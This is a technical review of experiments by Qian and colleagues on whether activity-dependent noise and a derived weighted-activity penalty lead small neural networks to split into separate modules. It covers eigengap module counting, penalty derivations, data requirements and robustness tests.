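This equation adds the error to a unit's output, but in the accompanying description each unit adds the error to its summed input, before the leaky ReLU. For multiplicative noise the two versions are nearly the same. The noise multiplies the sum by a random factor near 1, which almost never changes the sum's sign, so the leaky ReLU's output is multiplied by the same factor. For additive noise the versions differ, because when the sum is negative, the leaky ReLU would reduce an error added before it to a tenth of its size. Anyone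 repeating the experiment would have to check the public code.

### Counting modules from the weights

Qian and colleagues looked for modules one layer at a time, using the eigengap:

1. Take the incoming weights of each unit, ignore their signs, and scale them so that their squares add up to 1. A negative connection carries information just as a positive one does, so only size matters.
2. For each pair of units, multiply the scaled weights input by input and add the products. The sum is 1 if the two units draw on the same inputs in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no input. These sums form the similarity matrix S.
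3. Compute the normalised Laplacian, I − D⁻¹S, with the similarities as link strengths.
4. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and find the largest gap between neighbours.

A layer that keeps the four inputs separate has four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1, so the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues comes after the fourth.

A simple case shows how strict this test is. Suppose the 32 units of the first hidden layer form four groups of eight, and each unit weights its group's input by 1 and the other three inputs by c. The second, third and fourth eigenvalues are then equal, all later ones are 1, and the gap after the fourth is ((1 − c)/(1 + 3c))².

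| Stray weight c | Gap after the first eigenvalue | Gap after the fourth | Modules counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

The count drops from four to one once the stray weights exceed about 9 per cent of the main weight. Weights drawn at random from a normal distribution give a gap of only about 0.1 after the fourth eigenvalue, so a network is unlikely to pass the test by chance.

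The first hidden layer has four inputs. If its units fall into four groups that share no inputs, each group must read exactly one, so the modules match the parts of the task. The modularity score Q does not guarantee this match. In later layers, the four groups could in principle fail to match the groups in the layer before. Qian and colleagues showed how the groups connect by sorting the units by group and plotting the weight matrices, in which separate pathways appear as four blocks. The sorting method always produces four groups, even in a mixed network, so the plots are convincing only together with the gap.

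### Results for each kind of noise

| Noise in training | Network and task | Four modules? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaky ReLU, four random functions | No |
| Additive | Same | No |
| Poisson-like | Same | Yes |
| Multiplicative | Same | Yes |
| Dropout, probability 0.05 | Same | Yes |
| Multiplicative | Linear without biases, copying four inputs | No |
| Poisson-like | Linear with one hidden layer, copying four inputs of which only one is active at a time | Yes |

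The central comparison is between the first four rows, which use the same network, task and loss. The goal never changes, and the loss contains no reward for modules. The split therefore depends on the noise and how it varies with activation.

This result also bears on whether noise is just an implicit connection cost. Additive noise acts much like a penalty on squared weights, but it did not separate the network, so a general pressure towards smaller weights was not enough here.

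The three kinds of noise also differ in amount, which weakens the comparison. At the same strength of 0.1, additive noise is the largest of the three for activations below 1 and the smallest for activations above 1. The network can change these amounts as it learns. If it doubles the activations of a layer and halves the weights that read them, it computes the same function, but the additive error that reaches the next layer falls by half. Poisson-like error falls by about 30 per cent, and multiplicative error does not fall. Larger activations therefore protect the network against additive noise, as one would expect with graded units, and give it less protection against Poisson-like noise, which nonetheless produced modules. Qian and colleagues do not report how large the activations became, or whether stronger additive noise would have had any effect.

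Additive noise can improve a division of labour when the modules already exist. In *MeMo*, Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues (2024) built robot controllers in which a central "boss" network sends signals to separate modules for parts such as legs, and added noise of constant size to those signals during training. The modules learned to respond strongly to only a few directions in the boss's signal, and so handled more of the coordination within each leg. When the researchers froze the modules of a six-legged robot and retrained the boss from scratch, it learned much faster than with modules trained without noise. However, the designers had assigned the joints to modules in advance, so the division into modules did not come from the noise.

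Qian and colleagues also report no repeat runs from other random starts. They show example weight matrices for each kind of noise, but it is unknown how often networks separate under Poisson-like noise or fail to separate under additive noise.

### Do the units have to be nonlinear?

A linear network trained to copy its four inputs under multiplicative noise stayed densely mixed. Qian and colleagues conclude that the nonlinearity and the biases are likely essential for separation. But this control also had to change the task, since a linear network can't compute nonlinear functions, and the task may itself matter. A network can undo a sum of two inputs with a subtraction, but a nonlinear function applied to that sum is much harder to undo. A cleaner control would keep the leaky ReLUs and the biases and change only the task to copying. If that network split into separate circuits, the nonlinearity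 of the task could not be the reason.

The linear network in the last row of the table did separate, so nonlinear units are not strictly necessary. It had a single hidden layer of 32 units, and only one of its four inputs was nonzero in each training example. Under Poisson-like noise, the hidden units divided themselves among the inputs, and all 32 stayed in use. This run differs from the failed one in the kind of noise, the depth of the network and the inputs, so it does not show which difference mattered, although a calculation by Qian and colleagues suggests that the inputs did.

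*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves that, in deep linear networks, robustness to errors in the weights favours hidden layers whose activity is specific to the task, whereas robustness to errors in the inputs does not. Task-specific activity is a weaker property than separation because it concerns only which inputs produce similar hidden activity. Rotating that activity across the units can mix it thoroughly without changing any of the similarities, so the theorem is compatible with the mixed network in the linear control.

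The type of nonlinearity may matter as well. Saha and colleagues trained networks of softplus units (softplus is a smoothed version of the ReLU) and networks of tanh units on the same cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, 74 per cent of softplus units specialised in one of them, compared with 30 per cent of tanh units. When the parts had to be groups of units, the softplus networks scored 0.59 on the double-dissociation index and the tanh networks scored zero. Saha and colleagues did not vary the noise, so their results do not test the noise proposal. But the results suggest that units like the ones Qian and colleagues chose tend towards separation anyway, and that the same noise might have less effect in a tanh network.

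### Stronger noise, cleaner separation, worse fit

In the best-replicated result, networks trained with weak noise were accurate but their computation stayed mixed, while those trained with strong noise were modular but fit the four functions poorly. Qian and colleagues trained networks under multiplicative noise of increasing strength, with five independent runs. As the noise increased, so did the gap after the fourth eigenvalue in the first hidden layer and the error on test examples with the noise switched off. The main experiments used a strength of 0.1 because it lies near the balance point between modularity and accuracy.

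This sweep comes closest to a proper test of whether training with noise leads networks to split their computation into separate circuits, because only the noise changes and the runs start from different random weights. A gradual rise in separation is also harder to dismiss as an accident than a single separated network would be.

The rise in error is harder to interpret. Qian and colleagues attribute it to noise disturbing gradient descent, but training may instead be working as intended. Under noise, the best network has the lowest total of misfit and random error, so it may fit worse but have less random error. Qian and colleagues describe their networks as small for the task. Larger networks would have more units over which to average the noise, and might separate with a smaller rise in error.

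A noise-free test can also make a network look worse than it is. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, on tasks such as computing a sine and steering through a maze. When the noise entered before the activation function, the networks often performed best with noise at or near the training level. This happens because functions like the ReLU treat positive and negative noise differently. A ReLU unit with a summed input of 0 outputs 0 without noise, but it outputs 0.04 on average when the input noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Training adapts the network to this offset, so switching the noise off shifts the network's outputs.

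Eckstein and Srinivasan found that networks performed best with no noise added after the activation function. Qian and colleagues' equation adds noise at that point, so the rise in error is probably a real loss of performance. But the two experiments differ in other ways, including that the noise in the recurrent networks had a constant size. Measuring the error along the sweep with the noise left on would help settle the question.

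### Dropout in the same network

Qian and colleagues also trained the network with dropout, setting each activation to zero with probability 0.05. This zeroes an average of 1.6 of the 32 units in a layer at each step. The typical error is about 22 per cent of the activation, more than twice that of the multiplicative noise in the main experiments. The network again formed four modules.

Backup copies alone would not explain the layer's split into four groups, because duplicates of mixed units would still each have drawn on several inputs. The pathways may well contain backup copies too, since dropout removes at least one member of a group of eight in about a third of all steps, but the eigengap does not measure duplication. The result again comes without reported repeats, and it is little evidence about the image classifiers in which dropout was common, because their tasks do not divide into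 such clearly separate parts.

### Beyond four independent functions

Every network in these experiments is tiny. In every task, the inputs are statistically independent, no output needs more than one of them, and the outputs have no steps in common, so sharing is never useful and a complete split is the ideal solution. Most real tasks have parts that overlap. Qian and colleagues did try tasks in which two of the four channels had to mix, but they used the penalty they had derived from the noise instead of the noise itself.

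Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, studied overlapping tasks in larger networks without noise. Their networks had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units and learned five rules at once from the same pair of binary inputs: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The training loss included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. To find the part of a network responsible for a rule, they silenced each weight in turn, kept the quarter with the largest effect on that rule's output, and removed the rest. Each part largely preserved performance on its own rule but did worse on the others. They also scored how far important weights serve a single rule. In the deepest of the three hidden-layer blocks, the median score over 30 runs was 0.88 with a strong penalty and 0.28 without one. The first block remained mostly shared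 between rules.

This result may not conflict with the copying network, which became sparse but not modular under the same kind of penalty, because the two measures differ. Shi and colleagues measured which outputs each weight affects, whereas the eigengap measures whether units draw on separate inputs. Weights close to the outputs can specialise in one rule while still using features that all the rules share, so a network could score well on Shi and colleagues' measure without having separate pathways.

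The eigengap has the opposite limitation, since it measures only the wiring. This hardly matters for a complete split, because a pathway that receives only x₁ can compute only functions of x₁. It matters more for partial splits, such as those at the weaker noise levels in the sweep, where small weights between groups can still carry information. Qian and colleagues did not disable groups of units in their noise-trained networks to see which outputs got worse.

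As of December 2026, these experiments seem to have no published replication or direct extension. Either would take little compute, since the networks have only about 2,400 weights and biases. The most useful additions would be repeated runs for each kind of noise, additive noise at several strengths, and a leaky-ReLU network trained only to copy its inputs.

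## Why noise that grows with activity favours separate pathways

Training under noise lowers the average loss over many random draws of the noise. This average equals the loss without noise plus the loss that the noise adds. If the added loss is lower for a separated network than for a mixed one that computes the same function, gradient descent will tend towards the separated one. To explain the experiments of Qian and colleagues, the added loss should differ between separated and mixed networks under Poisson-like and multiplicative noise, but not under additive noise. This follows from algebra in some simple networks, but nobody has proved it for deep nonlinear networks.

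### The extra error from one hidden layer

Take a network with one layer of hidden units. Unit j has activation h_j and receives an independent random error η_j with mean zero. The output layer is linear, so output k is

y_k = Σ_j w_kj (h_j + η_j) + b_k

The noise shifts this output by Σ_j w_kj η_j. In the square of that sum, the products of errors from different units average to zero because the errors are independent. Only the terms w_kj² η_j² remain. Their average follows from the noise formula ⟨η_j²⟩ = σ²|h_j|^α, and adding up all outputs gives

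extra error = σ² Σ_j ‖w_j‖² |h_j|^α

where ‖w_j‖² is the sum of unit j's squared outgoing weights. Each unit therefore contributes the product of how noisy it is and how strongly the outputs depend on it. At σ = 0.1, a unit with activation 4 and outgoing weights of 1 and 2 adds 0.05 under additive noise, 0.2 under Poisson-like noise and 0.8 under multiplicative noise.

The formula is exact for a squared loss, even if the noise is strong and the hidden units are nonlinear. The noise does not interact with the network's existing misfit, because the errors it adds average to zero. In *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014) had already derived the formula for autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input.

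### Additive noise as a weight penalty

When α = 0, the extra error does not depend on the activations. It is σ² times the sum of all squared outgoing weights, which is the standard L2 penalty (weight decay) on the output layer.

In a linear network, an L2 penalty gives no advantage to separated hidden layers over mixed ones. The hidden activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the point mixes the units, and rotating the outgoing weights in the same way restores the outputs. The first layer of a linear network can perform any such rotation, and because rotations preserve lengths, the sum of squared weights stays the same. ReLU units may be unable to produce the rotated activations, since these can be negative. Qian and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that L2 penalties also fail to favour separate pathways in other networks.

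The best-known result of this kind is about input noise. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that training with weak additive input noise has the same effect as penalising the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For the output layer alone, whose inputs are the hidden activations, those derivatives are the outgoing weights, so the penalty is again the L2 penalty. For a whole network, the derivatives depend only on the function it computes, so two networks that compute the same function have the same penalty even if they are wired differently. Input noise therefore doesn't favour separate pathways, as the copying network also showed.

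### Multiplicative noise and dropout

With α = 2 the extra error depends on the average squared activation. If the hidden units are linear and the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance s², this average is s²‖v_j‖², where v_j holds the incoming weights of unit j. The extra error becomes

σ²s² Σ_j ‖w_j‖² ‖v_j‖²

so each unit contributes the product of its squared incoming and outgoing weights.

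Dropout leads to the same expression. Implementations usually divide the surviving activations by 1 − p, where p is the dropout probability, so that the average stays at h. The variance is then h²p/(1 − p), or about 0.053h² when p is 0.05. Without this rescaling, the mean squared error is ph², which is nearly the same for small p. *Dropout* (Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact penalty for one hidden layer of ReLU units as p/(1 − p) times the sum over units of each unit's squared outgoing weights times its mean squared activation.

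*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) proves that in linear networks the product ‖w_j‖‖v_j‖ is the same for every hidden unit at the optimum. Its theorems imply that the lowest possible noise penalty for copying four inputs exactly through r hidden units is 16/r, in units of σ²s², or 0.5 with 32 units. A separated network with eight units per input reaches this minimum, and so does a network in which every unit receives all four inputs with weights of equal size, as long as the pattern of signs lets the output layer recover each input.

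Multiplicative noise therefore does not favour separate pathways in a linear network with one hidden layer. This agrees with the control experiment, in which the linear network stayed mixed, although that network was deeper.

### Poisson-like noise with one active input

With α = 1 the cost depends on the average absolute activation, which usually has no simple formula. An exception is a linear network in which exactly one input is active in each example, with size 1. When input i is active, the activation of unit j is just the weight v_ji. Summed over one example for each input, the extra error is

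σ² Σ_j ‖w_j‖² Σ_i |v_ji|

Qian and colleagues call this the L12 penalty because it multiplies an L1 term (absolute sizes) by an L2 term (squares). Among units whose incoming weights have the same squared length, the penalty is lower for those with a single input. For example, the absolute sizes add up to 1 for weights of (1, 0), 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71), and 2 for four equal weights of 0.5.

The L12 penalty also worked without noise and with ordinary inputs. When Qian and colleagues used it to train a linear network with 32 hidden units to copy four inputs, the units were divided among the inputs and all remained in use. An L2 penalty left the same network densely mixed.

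### The copying network, separated and rotated

The network that copies two inputs makes these cases easy to compare. In the separated version, each hidden unit holds one input and all nonzero weights are 1. The mixed version rotates the hidden activity by 45 degrees:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

In both versions the squared weights of each layer add up to 2, so neither has an advantage from the overall size of its weights. The table gives the extra error divided by σ². The inputs differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

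| Noise | Inputs | Separated | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Any | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplicative | Independent, mean 0, variance 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson-like | One active at a time, total for both examples | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Poisson-like | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the third row, when one input is active, the separated network has activations of 1 and 0, which total 1, and the rotated network has two activations of size 0.71, which total 1.41. In the fourth row, the absolute value of each input averages 0.5. The absolute value of x₁ + x₂ averages 2/3, which is 0.47 after division by √2. Mixing therefore makes the activations slightly smaller on average.

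The reversal comes from the shape of the input distribution. Rotation does not change the average squared activation here, but it can change the average absolute activation. For a given mean square, the average absolute activation is lower when activations are usually near zero and occasionally large. Inputs that are active one at a time already have this pattern, and mixing them weakens it. Mixing uniformly distributed inputs strengthens it, because their sum is more often near zero than far from it. If the inputs are independent and follow the same bell curve, the two networks have the same average absolute activation.

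The main experiment also used uniform inputs, for which Poisson-like noise would slightly favour mixing in a linear copying network. The separation that Qian and colleagues observed must therefore depend on something this calculation leaves out, such as the nonlinear units, the nonlinear task or the depth of the network.

Comparing networks at unequal weight scales can also mislead. The original sum-and-difference network has hidden units x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and outgoing weights of size 1/2. Its additive-noise penalty is 1, half that of the separated network, only because its activations are larger. With one active input, its Poisson-like noise penalty is 2, which removes the advantage of separation.

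### What ReLU units and biases change

Qian and colleagues suspected that nonlinearity and biases are essential, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose the hidden units are ReLUs, which cannot output negative values, and the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. A unit that copies x₁ needs a bias of 1 to keep its sum from going negative. A rotated unit needs a bias of √2, because (x₁ + x₂)/√2 can fall to −√2. The output layer subtracts these constants, but the noise grows with the full activation, including the bias, so the rotated unit's larger bias adds more noise.

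| Noise | Separated, with biases | Rotated, with biases |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Poisson-like | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Multiplicative | 2.67 | 4.67 |

Here, separation lowers the loss under both kinds of activity-dependent noise and makes no difference under additive noise, as in the experiments. A unit with more inputs but the same total squared weight needs a larger bias and becomes noisier. Theories based on energy use rely on a similar argument, with a direct penalty on activity in place of noise.

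However, a network with spare units can avoid the biases. One ReLU can carry the positive part of a signal and another the negative part, and the output layer subtracts one from the other. When four such units copy two inputs, the noise penalty under Poisson-like noise is 1.00 if the inputs are separated and 0.94 if they are rotated. Under multiplicative noise, it is 0.67 for both. These penalties are lower than with biases, and separation no longer has an advantage. The networks in the experiments had 32 units per layer for four inputs, so they had spare units.

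The nonlinear task probably matters because its outputs have to bend. The paired ReLUs work because their bends cancel and leave a straight line. If y₁ has to bend where x₁ crosses a certain value, a unit that reads x₁ + x₂ cannot supply the bend, because the bend would move with x₂. In a network with one hidden layer that fits such a function exactly, only units that read x₁ alone can supply the bends in y₁, and mixed units can contribute at most straight-line parts. This argument does not extend to deeper networks, because a later layer can recover x₁ from a mixture before bending it.

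### Signals that no longer cancel

Qian and colleagues also give a more direct explanation of why separation helps. In their account, a mixed network relies on irrelevant inputs cancelling exactly, and noise disturbs that cancellation.

For example, suppose an output should equal x₁ and reads three hidden units, one holding x₁ and two holding x₂. The output adds one copy of x₂ and subtracts the other, so they cancel and the output is correct when there is no noise. If each unit has independent additive noise with standard deviation 0.1, each contributes a variance of 0.01, and the output's error variance is 0.03. If the output read only the x₁ unit, its error variance would be 0.01.

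Additive noise triples the error variance here, as does activity-dependent noise when all activations have size 1. Cancellation alone therefore cannot explain why additive noise did not split the network into separate pathways.

Cancellation does not always add error either. In the rotated copying network, x₂ reaches y₁ by two routes that cancel, yet the error variance of y₁ under additive noise is only 0.01. Each hidden unit contributes half of that variance, and both units also carry x₁. Noise in the hidden layer favours removing connections that carry only irrelevant signals, but removing a connection that also carries a useful signal may not help.

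### Larger activations instead of separate circuits

Another possible reason why additive noise failed is that larger activations reduce its effect. If a linear or ReLU unit's activation grows by a factor s and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor, the unit's share of the extra error changes by the factor

s^(α − 2)

For any α below 2, a network can make the penalty from noise arbitrarily small by increasing its activations. A deep ReLU network can protect all its hidden layers at once by scaling up the first weight matrix and all the hidden biases and scaling down the last weight matrix.

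Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, found this kind of growth in image classifiers. They trained networks with additive noise and compared them with networks whose weights were restricted to between −1 and 1. With batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, the unrestricted weights grew to between 13 and 51 times the size of the restricted ones, depending on the layer. The unrestricted network also tolerated more noise than the restricted one. Without batch normalisation, the ratio ranged only from 0.6 to 1.7, and the restriction made almost no difference to robustness.

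The network of Qian and colleagues apparently had no batch normalisation, so its weights may not have grown much. Two of their other results also suggest that scaling is not the main explanation. Poisson-like noise separated the network, even though larger activations reduce the effect of that noise too. An L2 penalty on every layer did not separate the network, although it discourages large incoming weights and so stops the network from using them to reduce the effect of noise. The penalty's symmetry under rotation better explains this failure.

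An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by applying additive noise while holding the activations at a fixed scale. The network should now separate if scaling is the reason, but stay mixed if symmetry is the reason.

Networks can also withstand multiplicative noise without splitting into separate pathways. Borras and colleagues added multiplicative noise to single layers of classifiers with batch normalisation. Some layers tolerated noise with a standard deviation of up to 10¹⁰ while accuracy fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The activations had split into two clusters, one near zero and one far from it. Multiplicative noise does not affect a unit at zero, so the network could carry information through which units were active, much as a Boolean network does.

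### A penalty for deep networks

In a deep network, noise from an early layer passes through all later ones, which makes the exact extra error hard to calculate. Qian and colleagues simplify the problem by taking one layer at a time. They calculate the error that each layer's noise causes in the summed inputs of the next layer, and ignore what happens to it afterwards. Adding up the layers and leaving out the factor σ² gives the weighted-activity penalty:

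L_WA = Σ_ℓ Σ_j ‖w_j‖² |h_j|^α

where ℓ runs over the layers and j over the units in each layer. They add this penalty to the ordinary loss and train without noise.

The sum only approximates the error at the output. Qian and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that weak noise is enough for separation and by assuming that later layers damp the effect. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) provides some evidence against this assumption. It reports that noise, whether additive or multiplicative, lowers a classifier's accuracy more in the first of three hidden layers than in the last. The weighted-activity penalty gives all layers equal weight, so it may understate the effect of noise in early layers.

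In another respect, the penalty is stricter than the noise. If a unit has no effect on any output, errors in its summed input do no harm, but the penalty still counts the weights leading into it, so it could remove connections that the noise would not.

Other work tracks the effect of noise through to the output. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) analyses noise in every hidden layer and relates the main term of the resulting penalty to the Sobolev norm, which measures how large a function and its derivatives are. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) derives the complete dropout penalty for deep linear networks. This penalty contains the product of the squared weights along each path from input to output, plus other terms, all of which are unchanged by rescaling. Neither paper shows that separated layouts have the lowest penalty in deep nonlinear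 networks.

The case for the weighted-activity penalty therefore rests on experiments. Qian and colleagues tested it on the task with four independent functions, using the same network with three hidden layers, and compared the results with those from other penalties and other types of unit.

| Penalty | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted activity, α = 2 | ReLU type | Four modules |
| Weighted activity, α = 1 | ReLU type | Four modules |
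| Squared activations alone | ReLU type | Modules, but some units stay inactive |
| L12, applied to each layer | ReLU type | Modules, with a moderate number of inactive units |
| L1 | ReLU type | Very sparse, with unstable eigenvalues |
| L2 | ReLU type | No modules |
| Weighted activity, α = 2 | Sigmoid | Less modular than with ReLU |
| Weighted activity, α = 2 | Tanh | Slightly less modular than with sigmoid |

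The first two rows show that a fixed penalty with roughly the same average effect as noise is enough to produce separation, so random disturbance is not necessary. Noise plausibly works through this average effect, but a network trained under real noise could still separate for additional reasons.

The penalty on squared activations also produced modules, although it ignores the weights. Multiplying activity by the outgoing weights therefore seems to matter less for separation than for keeping units in use. A plain activity penalty pushes every active unit towards zero, even one that hardly affects the outputs. Under the weighted-activity penalty, a unit with small outgoing weights is barely penalised and can become useful later in training. The L12 penalty is also weighted but still left some units inactive. Qian and colleagues suggest that these units' weights reached zero too early in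 training, after which the gradient was too small to make the units active again.

Inactive units also make modules harder to count. The count begins by scaling each unit's incoming weights to a length of 1, which is impossible for a unit whose incoming weights are all zero. This problem may partly explain the unstable eigenvalues under the L1 penalty.

Qian and colleagues had predicted the weaker results for sigmoid and tanh units. They replace the input activity in each example with its average. The penalty from multiplicative noise is then the same as in a linear network, except for an extra factor that depends on the slope of each unit's activation function. Sigmoid and tanh level off for large inputs, so the slope there is close to zero and the penalty nearly vanishes. For small inputs tanh is almost a straight line, and multiplicative noise does not favour separation in linear units.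 The prediction was correct, but the approximation is rough, and it does not show that ReLU networks must separate.

### Tasks that require some mixing

The penalty would be of little use if it separated pathways that a task needs to combine. Qian and colleagues tested whether it does, using two variants of the task that mix the second and third channels by a 45-degree rotation. The network had to mix the two inputs before applying the four functions in one variant, and mix the outputs of the two functions in the other.

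When the inputs had to mix, the first hidden layer had three modules and the later layers had four. The network combined the two inputs at the start and then kept the resulting signals apart. When the outputs had to mix, all three hidden layers had four modules and the network mixed them in the final layer.

These results show that the penalty does more than keep the original inputs apart. In the first variant, the network had to construct two of the four signals because the input did not contain them. Both variants still consist of four separate nonlinear functions with a single linear mixing step at one end.

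### Average cost and actual training

A penalty describes only the average effect of noise. At each training step, noise adds to the gradient both the penalty's gradient, which is the same for every draw of the noise, and a random part that averages to zero. Over many small steps the random parts largely cancel, but with larger steps they may not.

In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) studied dropout in networks with one very wide hidden layer. They found that as the width grows without limit, the penalty remains only if the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, shrinks in proportion to 1/width, and they consider such small rates impractical. At larger rates, dropout becomes equivalent to skipping the updates of randomly chosen units. They recommend adding the penalty directly to the loss because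 this is more efficient. The weighted-activity penalty does this for a deeper network.

Their limit may not describe layers of 32 units well, but the linear formula shows the same trend at finite width. The lowest penalty from multiplicative noise for copying four inputs with r hidden units is 16/r, so it falls from 0.5 with 32 units to 0.016 with 1,024. Wide layers can average out independent errors. Arora and colleagues also found that a fixed dropout rate had less effect in wider digit classifiers. If width also weakens the effect of noise on separation, noise that splits a small network into separate pathways may have little effect on a large one.

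Strong noise may also prevent units from taking on different parts of a task. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, derived exact equations for a network with one hidden layer that learns to imitate a second network. Early in training, each of its hidden units resembles every hidden unit of the second network equally. This state is unstable without dropout, so each unit eventually specialises in imitating one unit of the second network, but enough dropout makes the state stable and prevents this specialisation. The result holds for small learning rates and for networks with the same number of hidden units, so the learner has no spare units to serve as backups. The task also has a single output that sums all the parts, so the result does not directly contradict Qian and colleagues, who found four modules under weak dropout.

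Duplication is another way to withstand multiplicative noise. In *Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise*, Zhang, Zhang and Li (2018) point out that the next layer can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by summing correlated units, whereas scaling up a unit does not improve it. Suppose a unit reads eight others with equal weights, each carrying a signal of variance 1 and independent multiplicative noise with standard deviation 0.1. If all eight carry the same signal, the summed signal has variance 64 and the summed noise has variance 0.08, a ratio of 800. If they carry two copies each of four independent signals, the ratio is only 200.

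This suggests a reason for later units to take input from a single pathway, but a better ratio in each unit may not reduce the error at the output. In the linear copying network, mixed and separated layouts have the same minimum loss. The predicted rise in correlation is also uncertain. Poole and colleagues found that additive noise, Poisson-like noise and dropout all made activations in a digit classifier sparser and less correlated than in a network trained without noise.

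Grouping among hidden units does not by itself show that a network has separate pathways. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that dropout makes the incoming weights of hidden units gather around a few directions, so that many units respond to the same combination of inputs. The groups are separate pathways if each direction corresponds to a single input, but eight units that all respond to x₁ + x₂ form an equally tight group in which every unit mixes the two inputs.

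## How much data separation needs and what it gains

The noise experiments did not show how much data a network needs before it separates, or whether separation helps with anything besides coping with noise. Qian and colleagues ran most of their further tests without injecting noise during training. In some they used the weighted-activity penalty instead, and in others they built separate pathways into the network from the start.

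In the two mixing tasks, networks trained under the penalty mixed channels only where the task required it. Qian and colleagues suggest using this to find where an unfamiliar task combines its factors. However, in the variant that mixes the inputs, the count of three modules in the first hidden layer probably understates the separation. Units that hold the two rotated signals weight x₂ and x₃ by (0.71, 0.71) for a sum and (−0.71, 0.71) for a difference. The count ignores signs, so it puts both kinds of unit in one module. The next layer had four modules, which would hardly be possible if the first layer had not kept the two signals apart.

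### The number of samples at which modules appear

Qian and colleagues measured how many training examples separation requires. They varied the number of independent factors, D, and widened the hidden layers in proportion. They then trained networks under the penalty on different numbers of examples and recorded the gap after the D-th eigenvalue. For each D, the gap stayed small until the number of examples neared a threshold, N*, and then rose in an S-shaped curve. The threshold grew exponentially with D.

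Their explanation starts from what a network has to find out. Output y₁ depends only on x₁ if its slope with respect to every other input is zero, so a learner that could fit any function must estimate those slopes from examples. Suppose the true function is y₁ = x₁², and one example lies at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. Two others lie nearby, at (1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 0.9), and their outputs are higher by 0.21 and 0.44. If a and b are the slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂, then approximately

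0.1a + 0.2b = 0.21

0.2a − 0.1b = 0.44

which gives a = 2.18 and b = −0.04. The true slopes are 2 and 0, so the estimate correctly suggests that x₂ is irrelevant. If the two neighbours lie five times as far away in the same directions, the estimates become 2.9 and −0.2, because the function curves in between. It is then much harder to tell a zero slope from a small one.

With D inputs there are D unknown slopes, so the learner needs at least D neighbours, and somewhat more to average out the effect of curvature. Call the number βD, with β above 1. All of them must lie within a small cube of side Δx* around the first example. If the inputs spread evenly over a range of length L, a share (Δx*/L)^D of the examples falls in that cube. Setting N*(Δx*/L)^D equal to βD gives

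N* ≈ βD (L/Δx*)^D

The table uses β = 2 and a cube one quarter as wide as the range. These values are only illustrative.

| Factors D | Share of examples in the cube | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 64 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 2,048 |
| 8 | 1/65,536 | 1,048,576 |

A learner given the pairing of inputs and outputs in advance would need only about 8 examples in every row, since each example supplies one data point to all D single-input problems at once. The penalty therefore helps a network reach a separated solution, but the network still needs extra examples to learn that one exists.

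### Does every learner pay this price?

The argument assumes that the learner compares neighbouring examples. Statisticians have studied the similar problem of identifying which of a function's d inputs matter, when at most d* of them do. Comminges and Dalalyan (2012), in *Tight conditions for consistency of variable selection*, proved that if d* is fixed, this is possible whenever the logarithm of d is small compared with the number of samples. Squaring the number of inputs then only doubles the data needed. Earlier methods that fitted the function locally had guarantees only when d was at most about the logarithm of the sample size, so the data they required again grew exponentially with d. Comminges and Dalalyan avoid this by using all the samples together to break the function into waves and test whether the waves that involve a given input are larger than chance would produce.

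Comminges and Dalalyan's other main result agrees with Qian and colleagues. If the number of relevant inputs can grow, the data needed grow exponentially with that number, whatever the method. A learner that allows an output to depend on all D inputs at once therefore needs an amount of data exponential in D, while a learner that assumes each output depends on only a few inputs can avoid this growth. Each output in the four-function task has a single relevant input, so the exponential growth that Qian and colleagues measured probably comes from how their networks learn and not from the task. However, Comminges and Dalalyan did not intend their estimator as a practical procedure, and their proof does not show that gradient descent could do as well.

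### The robustness test and its confound

Qian and colleagues then tested whether networks trained under the weighted-activity penalty withstand noise better than those trained under an L2 penalty. They trained both kinds without noise, on varying numbers of examples, and measured the test loss with multiplicative noise of strength 0.1 in the hidden layers. With enough data, the weighted-activity networks had the lower loss. This advantage appeared at about the same number of examples as the gap after the fourth eigenvalue in the first layer did.

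They attribute the advantage to separation, since a separated network has no irrelevant inputs to cancel. But the advantage could also come directly from lowering the penalty, which estimates the error that multiplicative noise adds, and the test can't distinguish between these causes. At strength 0.1, lowering the penalty by 1 lowers that error by roughly 0.01, whether or not the network separates. In the linear copying task, for instance, a fully mixed network can reach the same minimum penalty as a separated one.

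Using L2 networks for comparison makes the test more lopsided. An L2 penalty corresponds to additive noise, which is different from the test noise, while the other networks had trained against something close to the test noise. Repeating the test with additive noise would show how much this matters, and the L2 networks might well win.

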